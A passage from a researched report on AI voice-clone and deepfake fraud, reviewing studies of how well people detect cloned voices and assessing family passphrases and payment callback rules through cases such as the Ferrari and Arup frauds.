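The second task was also easy. Only 11 of the 30 listeners found the clips easier to judge without it, and 6 found them easier to judge with it. The researchers suggest that a harder task might lower accuracy, or that hearing a clone depends on a different kind of attention from remembering digits. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. The task was also silent and visual, whereas a caller's demands occupy the same hearing and language abilities that the target needs to judge the voice. The listeners were aged 20 to 36, calm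 and on the lookout for fakes. The effects of a heavy mental load, a frightening one, and one that comes from the conversation itself remain untested.

### Voices that the listener knows well

A parent knows their child's voice, an advantage none of these listeners had. In *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices*, Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan recorded 16 couples who had been together for about five years on average. They extracted the "um"s and "mm"s, which lasted about 0.6 seconds each. Each participant heard these sounds from their partner, a stranger whose voice they had just learned, and a second stranger, and chose who was speaking.

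Participants recognised their partner 91% of the time, the voice they had just learned 64% of the time, and the other stranger 47% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time.

Kanber and colleagues used software to change the pitch of whole sentences and the apparent length of the speaker's vocal tract, the passage from the vocal cords to the lips. Recognition of a partner's voice fell with each step away from the original, ranging from 99% to 59%. The changes had much less effect on recognition of strangers' voices. People who know a voice well seem to accept a narrower range of sounds as belonging to it, which should help them reject a poor imitation.

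But nobody in that experiment tried to deceive the listeners, and a good clone copies the features by which they recognize a voice. Few tests have used fakes of familiar people, and their results are discouraging. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* describes a 2021 study by Vanessa Barnekow and colleagues, who cloned the voice of a professor their participants knew. Only 37% of the answers correctly identified the clone. Participants could also answer "no idea", so the other 63% of answers did not necessarily come from people who believed the voice was real.

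Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, found a similar weakness with silent videos of celebrities. Viewers accepted as real 27% of all manipulated clips and 32% of those showing people they knew well, but they correctly identified 95% of the clips of real look-alikes. Familiarity protected viewers well against look-alikes but not against copies made from the celebrity's own face. Whether the same holds for a close relative's voice is still an open question, and the most important one for distress calls. Researchers could answer it by repeating the experiment with the couples and adding clones of each partner's voice.

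### Laughter, sobs and screams

Much of what makes a voice recognisable is missing when the speaker is crying. Listeners identify a speaker partly by the pitch of the voice, the resonances of the throat and mouth, accent, pace and choice of words. Someone sobbing or screaming says few words and uses pitches that rarely occur in their speech. At very high pitches, the overtones are also too far apart to reveal much about the resonances.

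Lavan, Scott and McGettigan (2016), in *Impaired generalization of speaker identity*, asked people whether two sounds came from the same speaker, using spoken vowels, acted laughter and genuine laughter. Listeners did significantly worse with genuine laughter, over which the speaker has less control. They could not tell whether a laugh and a vowel came from the same speaker.

In a second experiment, listeners who knew the speakers did better than strangers throughout, but laughter reduced both groups' accuracy by about the same amount. According to Kanber and colleagues, these listeners were students of the speakers and may seldom have heard them laugh. A parent has heard a daughter cry many times, but perhaps not since she was a child, so her adult sob may be almost as unfamiliar as a lecturer's laugh is to a student.

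Screams carry some information about identity. In *Do human screams permit individual recognition?* (Engelberg, Schwartz and Gouzoules, 2019), listeners who heard two screams could tell better than chance whether the same person had produced both. But comparing two screams is easier than the parent's task of comparing a sob with a memory made up mostly of ordinary speech. Listeners in the laughter study failed when they had to compare different kinds of sound in this way.

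A criminal may therefore not need a clone. If people on the phone behaved like the listeners Barrington and colleagues tested with normal speech, roughly 11 of 100 would accept a stranger whose voice resembled their relative's, and 83 would accept a clone. Sobbing probably narrows that gap, because it hides differences between a stranger's voice and the relative's as well as flaws in the clone. Criminals who dial many numbers can succeed even if most people hang up, and an accomplice who can cry may convince the few who stay on the line. Such an accomplice is the other possible explanation of the voice that Deborah Del Mastro heard.

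### Training people to hear fakes

Practice helps a little. In the game, players averaged 67% accuracy in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds averaged 71%. Accuracy stopped rising after about 20 rounds. Part of the gain may not be learning, because people who are good at a game are more likely to keep playing, and only 136 of the 1,768 players reached round 50.

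Earlier studies of training have had mixed results. Müller and Choong cite a study by Kimberly Mai and colleagues that found minimal benefit, while *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* cites one by Noshaba Nasir Bhalli and colleagues in which training sessions helped students. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices but did not make their judgements more accurate. The researchers hope that more specialised training could teach people to use the differences their brains had registered.

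General security training seems to help even less. In the scam-script study, the nine of 22 participants who had attended a cybersecurity awareness programme misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips, compared with 10 for the whole group. The training was not randomly assigned, and such programmes usually deal with email.

Training has worked better with pictures. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to no lesson. The lessons ranged from written tips about common errors to a timed game of finding them. The best results were 13 percentage points above the untrained group's, and the trained people did not become more suspicious of real photographs.

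The lessons covered flaws that a person can look for, such as merged fingers or a mismatched reflection. Flaws in a voice are harder to name, and people often pick the wrong ones. In the test by Barrington and colleagues, listeners often mentioned background noise, but it did not help them. The worst fifth of listeners relied on breathing as much as on inflection, the rise and fall of the voice, while the best fifth relied mainly on inflection and paid more attention to pace. A lesson on inflection and pace would help a parent very little if the voice on the phone only sobbed.

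## The family passphrase

A passphrase lets a mother who hears sobbing on the phone ask for something that only her daughter knows, instead of having to decide whether the sobbing sounds like her daughter. The FBI put this idea first among the tips in its warning of 3 December 2024, ahead of its advice about distorted hands and a caller's tone of voice. In one sentence, the FBI advises families to create a secret word or phrase, but it doesn't explain how to choose one or when to ask for it.

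Banks, phone companies and charities now give the same advice. In Britain, Starling Bank's Safe Phrases campaign supports the government's anti-fraud campaign. Scotiabank's *Younger Canadians most confident in spotting AI-scams* recommends a family code word, as does the Canadian phone company TELUS (2025). The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, extends the advice to colleagues and close friends. An article on WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, goes further and suggests that a pre-agreed word could stop these scammers outright.

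### What a right answer proves

Security engineers call this kind of test a shared secret. Two people know something that nobody else knows, and either can recognise the other by asking for it.

A correct passphrase shows only that the caller knows it. To conclude that the caller is her daughter, a mother must assume that nobody else has learned it. A genuine caller may also be mistaken about what is happening. Gary Schildhorn phoned his daughter-in-law after criminals deceived him into believing that his son was in jail. He would have passed any identity test she set, and any money he asked her to pay would have gone to the criminals.

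A right answer is also stronger evidence of who someone is than a wrong one. The best figures come from the personal questions websites once used to let people back into locked accounts. Google (2015) estimated that an attacker with ten guesses would get two such answers right 1% of the time, while the real owner would recall both only 59% of the time.

Suppose a family's phrase performed equally well, and a listener thought a call had an even chance of being real. A right answer would make it about 98% likely that the caller is genuine (odds of 59 to 1). A wrong answer would make it only about 71% likely that the caller is fake (odds of 99 to 41), leaving a 29% chance that the caller is the real relative and has forgotten the phrase. If practice raised the relative's recall to 95%, a wrong answer would mean a fake about 95% of the time.

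Google's figures give a signal detection sensitivity (d′) of about 2.6, compared with 0.6 for players trying to identify clones from commercial services by ear. The criterion is about −1, so nearly all the errors are rejections of genuine relatives.

### Words, questions and duress signals

Families can set up the secret in several ways.

| Form | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word | The listener asks for the word and the relative says it | The request tells a captor that the listener is checking |
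| Question with an agreed answer | The listener asks an ordinary-sounding question and the relative gives the answer they agreed | Both people have more to remember |
| Improvised question | The listener asks about something private that both remember | The listener has to invent it during the call, and the answer may be online |
| Duress word | The relative slips the word into a sentence to signal that someone is forcing them to speak | A real victim may not think of it, so its absence proves little |

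The difference between a fixed word and an agreed question matters most when a caller has threatened to hurt the relative if anyone checks. In the earlier calculation, the parent needed to be 98% sure the call was fake before checking seemed worth the danger. An agreed question such as "Did you feed the tortoise?" sounds like something a distracted parent would say, while "What's the safe word?" is plainly a check. Asking the agreed question therefore seems less dangerous, so a parent can be less sure the call is fake before asking it.

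A duress word signals that the danger is real. A family that wants one should keep it separate from the passphrase, or a listener won't know whether the word means "this is me" or "someone is making me say this".

### The question that stopped a fake chief executive

In July 2024, an executive at the Italian carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The sender mentioned a big acquisition, asked for discretion and told the executive to be ready to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Lepido (2024) describes what followed in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, citing people familiar with the episode. A caller with a convincing version of Vigna's southern Italian accent said he was using a different phone because the matter was confidential. He said the deal might run into problems involving China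 and required a currency transaction.

The executive became suspicious and then noticed slight mechanical intonations. The executive apologised, explained the need to identify the caller, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The call ended abruptly.

The executive was already suspicious before asking the question that reports of this case tend to credit. The messages had come from an unfamiliar number with an unfamiliar profile picture, and the request was odd. The question then settled the matter in seconds. It was a good one, because the real Vigna would certainly remember the answer and a stranger would have had little chance of finding it. The executive also had much less to fear from asking than a parent does, since questioning the real Vigna would have caused only a moment's awkwardness.

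Even a weak question can stop a scam call. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 residents, aged 70 to 94, of an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. One described a caller who acted hurt that his grandmother did not know his name. When she said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, he hung up.

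A better-prepared caller would have had a name ready. According to LBC's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank*, criminals who copy a voice from social media can then identify that person's relatives. Some of the questions TELUS suggests are just as easy to research, since people often post about a friend's birthday or the family's last trip online. TELUS also suggests asking about a favourite childhood bedtime book, which is better.

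An agreed phrase avoids this problem because the family made it up, so nobody can look it up unless somebody puts it online. It also spares the listener from inventing a good question under stress, when thinking tends to be less flexible.

Improvised questions need no preparation and can be new each time, and a relative who has forgotten the family phrase may still remember last Sunday's lunch. They also work with a boss or a friend. A family can use the phrase as its main test and an improvised question as a backup, preferably one about a recent private moment that nobody photographed.

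### Guessing, reuse, silence and forgetting

People tend to choose poor secrets. In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (2015), the study behind Google's figures, Bonneau, Caron and colleagues found that personal questions were much less secure than user-chosen passwords. A significant cause was that users often gave untruthful answers. Some lied to make their answers harder to guess and others to make them easier to remember, according to Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea*.

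Guessing is a smaller danger on the phone than on a website, because a caller can make only one or two attempts before sounding suspicious. If a family picks a word at random from a list of 2,000 common ones, two guesses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A pet's name is far weaker because the caller may find it on Instagram. Once a family avoids such facts, making the phrase more complicated adds little protection and may make it harder to remember.

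A family passphrase is no longer safe to reuse once a criminal has heard it, and he can simply ask for it. For example, he could ring a grandfather in the grandson's voice, say that he has heard about scams, and ask the grandfather to prove who he is by giving the passphrase. He could then use it when he rings the grandmother. An agreed question and answer fail in the same way once a criminal has heard both. The person being asked for money should therefore be the one who asks for the passphrase, and should never say any part of it, even as a hint.

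A caller can also claim that the relative is unable to answer, or do nearly all the talking himself, as the man in Deborah Del Mastro's call did. The test can still work through him because it depends on the answer, not the voice. A real kidnapper who wants a ransom has good reason to ask his captive the question and pass on the reply, which an impostor can't do. But the impostor can say that the relative is unconscious, or threaten to hurt her for the delay. A refusal like that should count as a failed test, though a frightened parent may well accept the excuse.

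The people a passphrase is meant to protect can forget it. Help Net Security reports that 74% of users could correctly repeat their answer to "Favorite food?" after a month, 53% after three months and 47% after a year. Part of the decline came from changing tastes, which would not affect an invented phrase. But people think about food every day and may not think about the phrase for years.

A relative who really needs help will also be under stress, which generally makes recall worse. A father could hang up on his injured daughter because she cannot remember the word. A wrong answer should therefore lead to another check, such as a callback.

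### Remembering to ask

A passphrase is useless if the listener never asks for it. Many of the older people LaRubbio and colleagues interviewed had already agreed on code words with their families, and they considered shared knowledge a strong protection. The researchers pointed out that it works only if the person recognises a call as suspicious. Del Mastro never questioned the story, so she would not have used a passphrase she was saving for suspicious calls.

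Prospective memory is the ability to remember an intention at the right moment. Psychologists distinguish intentions that an event triggers, such as passing on a message when a colleague appears, from those tied to a time or to a point in a sequence of tasks. Asking for a passphrase is an event-based intention triggered by the call.

McGuire and Gutzwiller (2025), in *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control*, tested event-based and sequence-based intentions under stress and analysed the results of 101 people, most of them military officers. Participants drove a real robot through a series of rooms by video link, and in each room they sorted identity badges on a screen as military or civilian. In the event-based task, they had to remember to press a different key whenever a badge belonged to a medical doctor. In the sequence-based task, they had to remember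 to say the room number aloud after sorting the badges and before driving on.

The researchers put half of the participants under stress with difficult or impossible puzzles, a warning that their scores would be compared with their peers', and continuous white noise. Both groups responded correctly to about 93% of the doctors' badges. The stressed group remembered the room number 74% of the time, and the other group 46%. One explanation is that stress narrowed people's attention onto the task.

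Earlier experiments on event-based intentions found roughly similar results. In *Intention Retrieval and Deactivation Following an Acute Psychosocial Stressor*, Walser, Fischer and colleagues (2013) gave 82 people either a standard social stress test or a calm version of it. McGuire and Gutzwiller report that the two groups remembered equally well, and they describe another experiment in which people responded more slowly under stress.

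These results give some hope that fear alone won't erase a simple intention, but they are much weaker evidence about a distress call. The officers rated the stress as moderate at most. They had received their instructions shortly before the task, whereas a family may have agreed on its phrase years before the call. The badges said "M.D.", and a scam call carries no such label. Most importantly, the researchers excluded 15 of their 117 volunteers for failing a check of whether they remembered the instructions, and forgetting is the failure a family should worry about most.

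People can strengthen an intention by turning it into an "if this happens, I will do that" plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a well-known review in which such plans improved people's success at reaching goals by 0.65 standard deviations. It also cites a later review of health behaviour, where effects ranged from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured the behaviour objectively and from 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported their own. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) combined 42 studies with 12,957 participants and found an average effect of 0.31.

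The objective measures are the better guide to what someone will do on a real call, so an effect of about 0.3 seems a reasonable guess. If, without a plan, 30 listeners in 100 would remember to ask for the phrase, an effect of 0.3 would raise that number to about 41, and an effect of 0.65 would raise it to about 55.

Even 0.3 may be too optimistic for a frightened person. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors*, note that the link between cue and action tends to break down under a heavy cognitive load, which a caller can create by continuing to talk. If-then plans have also helped less outside the laboratory. Szarras-Kudzia and Niedźwieńska (2022), in *Implementation intentions speed up young adults’ responses to prospective memory targets*, asked 92 people to photograph their receipts for a week. Those who made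 an if-then plan took the photographs sooner, but did not remember to photograph a larger share of their receipts. Acting sooner still has some value on a distress call, since a mother who asks for the passphrase in the first minute has not yet sent money.

The wording of the plan probably matters more than its average effect. "If anyone in the family asks me for money by phone, I will ask about the tortoise" is probably a better plan than "If a call seems suspicious, I will ask for the phrase", because the scam always includes a request for money, while the caller works to prevent suspicion. Genuine relatives will sometimes have to answer the question too, but it takes them a few seconds.

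### How many families have a phrase, and whether it works

Surveys disagree about how common passphrases are. CommBank's *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026) reports that 74% of 1,988 Australians surveyed in September 2025 agreed that they should set up a safe word, but only 20% had done so. Scoop's *AI Scam Fears Drive Shift In New Zealanders’ Online Behaviour* gives a figure of 7% from the bank BNZ's survey of 1,070 New Zealanders in the same month. The two countries are unlikely to differ that much. BNZ seems to have asked how fears about AI had changed people's behaviour, so its figure may leave out families who already had a word for other reasons.

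The security firm Malwarebytes (2026) surveyed 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Its press release says that 13% had a family codeword, but its report on the same survey, *How AI is reshaping trust, identity and scams* (2026), says 18%. An earlier Malwarebytes survey found 10%. The true figure is probably between about 7% and 20% of households, and security firms such as Malwarebytes have an interest in publicising the danger.

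All the surveys count people who say they have a phrase, but they don't show how many could recite it or would think to use it. A Starling Bank survey of more than 3,000 people in Britain suggests that doubt alone will not make everyone ask for the phrase. In that survey, 8% said they would send whatever a supposed friend or relative urgently needed, even if the call seemed strange.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether family passphrases stop fake distress calls. The case for them rests on the logic of shared secrets, laboratory studies of memory, and stories such as the attempted fraud at Ferrari, which reached the press because it failed.

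A trial would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could recruit pairs of relatives who agree to receive practice scam calls within the next six months and to let the researchers clone their voices. They would randomly assign each pair to one of three groups: no advice, the FBI's single sentence, or a phrase with an if-then plan and a rehearsal. Months later, they would call one member of each pair in the other's cloned voice, describe a mild emergency, such as a lost wallet and an unpaid hotel bill, and ask for a transfer. The researchers would stop the call and explain it before any money moved.

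In some pairs, the real relative should instead call from an unfamiliar number with a genuine request. These calls are needed to measure how often people turn away family members who have forgotten the phrase. The researchers would record whether and how soon the listener asked for the phrase, whether the relative remembered it, and whether the listener agreed to pay.

If 10% of people given the FBI's sentence asked for the phrase, compared with 30% of those who had rehearsed, about 60 pairs per group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 360 pairs per group. The trial would be less frightening than a kidnapping call, so it would probably overstate how many people ask when they are terrified.

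### Setting up a phrase

Until such a trial exists, families have to rely on the evidence about how secrets and memories fail. That evidence favours an ordinary-sounding question about something that does not exist, with a silly answer. A family that has never owned a tortoise might agree on "Did you feed the tortoise?" and "He's moved to Leeds." The question is still useful if a real daughter forgets the answer, because she is likely to ask "What tortoise?", while an impostor may well bluff and say yes. Confusion is weaker proof than the right answer, and an impostor could fake it, so the family should then ask about something recent.

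The family should agree on the question face to face. The National Cybersecurity Alliance advises people never to share the word online and to use a different one for each group. A written copy is a reasonable compromise if it stays on paper, since a criminal in another country can't read a card in a wallet. The card can also include the plan, such as "Money? Ask about the tortoise," so a frightened person has less to remember.

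Rehearsal should cover asking for the passphrase as well as the words themselves. *Improving children's ability to remember intentions* describes the usual methods as repeating the if-then sentence aloud three times or picturing the situation for 30 to 45 seconds. In studies of young adults, doing both worked better than doing either alone. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family 'safe word' against AI voice-spoofing scams?*, Dan Woods, a digital security executive and former intelligence officer, has rehearsed a code word with his daughters, though he admits to being "a little over the top" about safety.

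For a more realistic rehearsal, one relative can ring another from a borrowed phone and ask for money. Since people forgot a quarter of their answers about food within a month, the first practice call should come within a few weeks, and later ones every few months. Everyone should also practise being the person in trouble, because that person has to give the answer.

The family should replace the question after anyone uses it on a real call, even if the caller turned out to be genuine, because other people may have overheard. It should also replace the question if someone types the answer into a message, or if a person who knows the answer leaves the family on bad terms.

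If the caller gives a wrong answer or says the relative can't speak, the listener should send nothing and try to reach the relative another way. Someone afraid to hang up can write "ring Sarah" on paper and hand it to whoever is nearby.

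## The Arup payment and the callback rule

When a family's question fails, or nobody has agreed on one, the listener can still end the call and contact the supposed caller some other way. Companies have used this check for years because criminals pose as chief executives and suppliers to obtain payments. In the best-known case where the check came too late, in January 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent criminals HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) after a video meeting in which every other participant was fake.

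### The message, the meeting and the transfers

In mid-January a member of the office's finance department received a message that appeared to come from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain. Kong reports in *‘Everyone looked real’* that the message concerned a secret transaction. Gizmodo reports that the employee worried it was phishing.

The sender invited him to a video conference. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that four to six other people seemed to attend, and that he recognised colleagues from the headquarters' finance department among them. He gave a short introduction and had no other chance to speak. The "chief financial officer" spent most of the meeting giving instructions and then ended it abruptly.

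The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, explains why nobody talked to him. Police believed the criminals had made the meeting video in advance from public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice, so it could not respond to anything he said. Afterwards they sent the remaining instructions by instant message.

Over about a week he made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he contacted head office. Police received the report on 29 January, according to the Hong Kong news site HKFP (2024).

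Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. In *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024), a spokesperson says the criminals used fake voices and images but did not compromise the firm's internal systems. In the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, calls the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering". He later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with free software. It took about 45 minutes and was not very convincing.

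The Standard reports that the fake officer also deceived other Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. It doesn't explain how the one-to-one calls worked if the criminals used only recordings. Arup has published little about its payment controls, so it isn't publicly known whether a second person approved the transfers.

### How the employee lost his doubt

The employee completed the first of the four steps of checking when he doubted the message. He then saw and heard what seemed to be people he knew in the meeting, which looked like excellent evidence that the message was genuine. He was in effect checking the message against the meeting, but the same criminals had produced both, so the meeting could not settle whether the message was real.

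As an invented example, suppose the employee thought the message had an even chance of being fake, and that a criminal had only a 1 in 100 chance of being able to stage a meeting with familiar colleagues. On those assumptions, seeing the meeting should lower his doubt from 50% to about 1%. But if any criminal who sends such an invitation can stage the meeting, his doubt should stay at 50%. If he reasoned as in the first case, his mistake was an outdated belief about what criminals can fake. Hong Kong police said that criminals had deceived people in one-to-one video calls before, but that this was the first such meeting they had seen with several fake participants.

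The number of faces on the call probably helped the criminals. Five colleagues who accept an instruction would normally provide five separate opinions that it is legitimate, but these five amounted to one because the same group had made them all. Similarly, Deborah Del Mastro's husband added no protection because he had adopted her belief.

No account of the case mentions a threat. The pressure came from rank, secrecy and apparent agreement, and was much weaker than a kidnapper's. A police inspector told The Standard that criminals pose as supervisors because subordinates generally don't interrupt them, and that they leave meetings in a hurry so that nobody asks for clarification. By the earlier formula, if the embarrassment of phoning head office was as bad for the employee as losing $1,000, and the possible loss was $25.6 million, a check was worth making at only a 0.004% chance of fraud.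 He didn't make one, perhaps because the meeting left him with no doubt at all, or because he gave his own embarrassment more weight than Arup's money.

A single question might have exposed the recording, as a question about a book exposed the fake Ferrari chief executive. RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reports that police advise people to ask questions during video meetings and to ask the other person to turn their head. Prakash suggests asking them to pick up a pencil. These tests would have worked against a recording in 2024, but they will become less useful as live fakes improve. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that, according to US prosecutors, criminals have more recently used AI to copy executives' voices, and sometimes their images, on phone and video calls with staff.

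### What the callback rule requires

Hong Kong police also advise people to confirm the details through regular channels. This is a callback, and the callback rule for payments has four parts.

1. End the contact. Leave the meeting, hang up or stop replying.
2. Take the number from a record that predates the request, such as the staff directory, a signed contract or the back of a bank card.
3. Reach the person who supposedly made the request, or a second approver who can confirm it independently, and go through the amount, the recipient and the account.
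4. Pay only after that person confirms. If nobody can be reached, don't pay.

The callback rule works because a better fake does not help a criminal pass it. A good enough fake can pass a check of the voice or face, but to pass a callback the criminal has to answer when the employee rings a number that was in the directory before the fraud began. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a criminal controls that number. If an employee thinks a payment request is 50% likely to be fraudulent and then hears the officer confirm it on the callback, the chance of fraud falls to about 0.1%.

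Voice cloning does still matter if a criminal has taken over the number, because a clone can then answer it convincingly.

The callback also has to reach the person who supposedly made the original request. The IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm* (2026) reports that criminals posing as a company's chairman on WhatsApp persuaded its chief executive to authorise a $36.3 million transfer for a supposed acquisition. He discovered the fraud only when he checked the acquisition afterwards. If an accountant had phoned the chief executive before paying, the chief executive would have sincerely confirmed the transfer, so a callback could have exposed the fraud only if it went to the chairman.

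### How companies, banks and the law use it

The FBI calls this kind of fraud business email compromise, in which someone poses as an executive, supplier or lawyer to redirect a company's payments. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints of it, with losses of $3.05 billion, second only to investment fraud. It made up about 2% of all complaints but 15% of the losses, and the average complaint involved about $123,000.

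The FBI's figures for AI include very little of this. PPC Land gives $30.3 million for business email compromise complaints that mentioned AI, about 1% of the total. That is too low to be the whole amount, since one alleged scheme, described below, took $20.4 million from five US organisations between July 2024 and February 2026. But most business email compromise probably still relies on ordinary emails, and a callback works just as well against those.

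The FBI advises businesses to confirm payment requests in person or by phone, and to confirm any change in account details with the person who made the request. Changed details deserve special attention because a criminal who has broken into a supplier's email can send a real invoice, for the right amount and on the expected date, with only the bank account altered. The request then won't seem odd to the customer. A rule that staff always call the supplier on the number in the contract to confirm new bank details doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious.

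Dual approval requires one person to enter a payment and another to release it. It adds little if both people rely on the same evidence. At Arup, a second approver might have released every transfer after hearing from the same fake officer, or after seeing only a note that said "confirmed with the CFO on video". Dual approval is stronger if the approver makes the callback personally.

US law gives companies a financial reason to accept such procedures. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law for business wire transfers in US states, lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure for confirming payment orders, and it names callbacks as an example. If the procedure is "commercially reasonable" and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer usually bears the loss from a fraudulent order, even if nobody at the company authorised it. Courts consider the customer's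 size and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar companies use. Under 2022 amendments, checking that an order came from a known email address or phone number is not by itself a security procedure.

In 2010 thieves used the login details of the American firm Choice Escrow to send $440,000 to Cyprus. The firm's bank, BancorpSouth, had offered dual approval, but the firm had declined it in writing. A federal appeals court ruled for the bank in 2014.

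The law would have helped a firm in Arup's position even less. An employee authorized to make payments ordered the transfers, so a bank that checked whether the order came from the customer would have confirmed it. Only the company could have discovered that its employee was following a criminal's instructions.

In Britain, the number 159 makes the second part of the rule easier for individuals to follow. Stop Scams UK, an industry group, launched it in 2021. Anyone who receives a worrying call about their bank account can hang up and dial 159, and an automated service connects them to their bank if it takes part, as most large ones do. Three digits are easy to remember, so a frightened customer doesn't need to look for a number in the text message that caused the alarm. The service never calls customers, so any incoming call from "159" is fake.

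### How callbacks fail

The most common way to defeat a callback may be to supply the person to call. In November 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against three people accused of taking about $129 million from companies. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that, in the alleged scheme, a fake chief executive asked an employee to help with a confidential transaction, then told the employee to contact a lawyer at a large international firm, who was also an impostor. Prosecutors say one of the accused used a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call".

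*A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) argues that the fake lawyer was there to stop anyone checking, which seems right. An employee who has spoken to both a chief executive and a lawyer may feel that two people have confirmed the payment. The employee can counter this tactic by finding the law firm's main number independently and asking for the lawyer by name, and by phoning the chief executive on a number already on file. Heaton notes that none of the three accused has been convicted on these charges and that one denies them.

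Criminals in Britain used to exploit the fact that on many landlines a call ended only when the caller hung up. A customer who put the receiver down on a criminal's call, then picked it up moments later to phone the bank, was still connected to the criminal. The criminal played a recording of a dial tone, let the customer dial, and answered as the bank. Phone companies later cut the time a line could stay open from as much as two minutes to a few seconds. Using a different phone avoids the trick. Someone with only one phone can ring a friend first, because a criminal still on the line is unlikely to sound like the friend or know who was meant to answer.

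Criminals can also steal a phone number through a SIM swap, in which they persuade a mobile company to move the number to a SIM card they hold. They then receive the owner's calls and texts. In January 2024 a man used a fake identity card in a phone shop to take over the number linked to the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. His accomplices used the number to get into the account and post a false announcement about bitcoin funds.

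SIM swaps seem to be a small threat to callbacks so far. The FBI recorded 971 SIM-swap complaints in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million, less than 1% of those from business email compromise. Criminals usually take over a number to receive login codes. To defeat a callback, they would have to pick the right person's number, take it over before the employee rang, and answer in a plausible voice. A company can guard against this by phoning a switchboard or a second person for large payments, since a criminal would then have to take over several lines.

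Call forwarding has the same effect with less work. In India, criminals talked people into dialling a short code that forwarded their incoming calls to another number, and in 2024 the government told phone companies to suspend forwarding by such codes. In South Korea, criminals have used a more troubling method that attacks the phone of the person making the callback. Fake banking apps detect when the customer rings the bank and connect the call to the criminal instead, while the screen shows the bank's real number, so the callback fails even if the customer does everything right. Calling from a second phone defeats this too, as long as that phone doesn't have the same app.

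A simpler problem for families is that relatives don't always answer. An unanswered phone frightens a parent who has just heard about a kidnapping, but it is weak evidence that the kidnapping is real. Suppose that 1 in 100 kidnapping calls reports a real emergency, which is probably too high, and that a safe daughter at work picks up half the time. Even if a daughter in danger never picks up, her not answering raises the chance of a real emergency only from 1% to about 2%. The parent should try her workplace, her friends and her location on a shared map before drawing any conclusion from the silence. A family can prepare by listing, for each member, three or four people who usually know where that person is.

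Businesses have the same difficulty with executives who are travelling. The callback rule works only if the payment waits when the executive can't be reached, and if the company has named someone else in advance who can confirm it. Banks can also delay payments, but a company that chooses to wait doesn't depend on its bank becoming suspicious.

Fear of delaying a superior is harder to remove, because an employee who phones the chief financial officer to ask whether he is real may feel that the call is an accusation. A similar fear led some participants in the Finnish experiment to click. Making the callback compulsory for certain payments is a better answer than telling staff to be brave, because an employee who makes the call is then following a rule and expressing no opinion about the caller. It also helps if senior executives announce the rule themselves and thank people who apply it to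 them. A genuine executive then expects the call, and anyone who objects to it has given the employee a reason to refuse the payment.

The callback rule has to apply to senior people too. In the Singapore case the chief executive made the payment himself, so a rule that covered only accountants would not have stopped him.

### How often people make the call

Nobody appears to have measured how often companies skip callbacks, or tested in a trial how many frauds callbacks prevent. Callbacks seem rare in ordinary life, since few people in the phishing survey had tried to phone the sender of an email they doubted.

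The alleged $129 million scheme allows a rough estimate of how often companies were deceived. Prosecutors say the three targeted thousands of companies. ABC News lists the losses of six victims, which average $5.3 million, so the total would correspond to about 24 victims of that size. If the others lost less, there may have been 50 or more. With at least 2,000 targets, that is a success rate of between 1% and 3%. Most companies therefore didn't pay, but they didn't necessarily phone anyone to check. Many employees may have ignored the first email, as busy participants did in the workload experiment.

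Published cases are also a biased sample, made up mainly of payments that nobody checked, because a company that stops a fraud with a phone call has little reason to tell the police or a newspaper. At Arup and in the Singapore case, as in the distress calls, contact with the real source ended the deception, but only after the money had gone.

Police and banks recover some of that money. The Singapore Police Force's *USD 12.8 Million Recovered From Business Email Compromise Scam* (2026) describes a recovery made with the bank OCBC and the Cambodian police. CNA's *Singapore-based petrochemical firm recovers US$12.8 million lost in business email scam* (2026) reports that the money was in a fraudulent bank account in Cambodia. In the $36.3 million case, the criminals sent the money to overseas accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and police seized only part of it.

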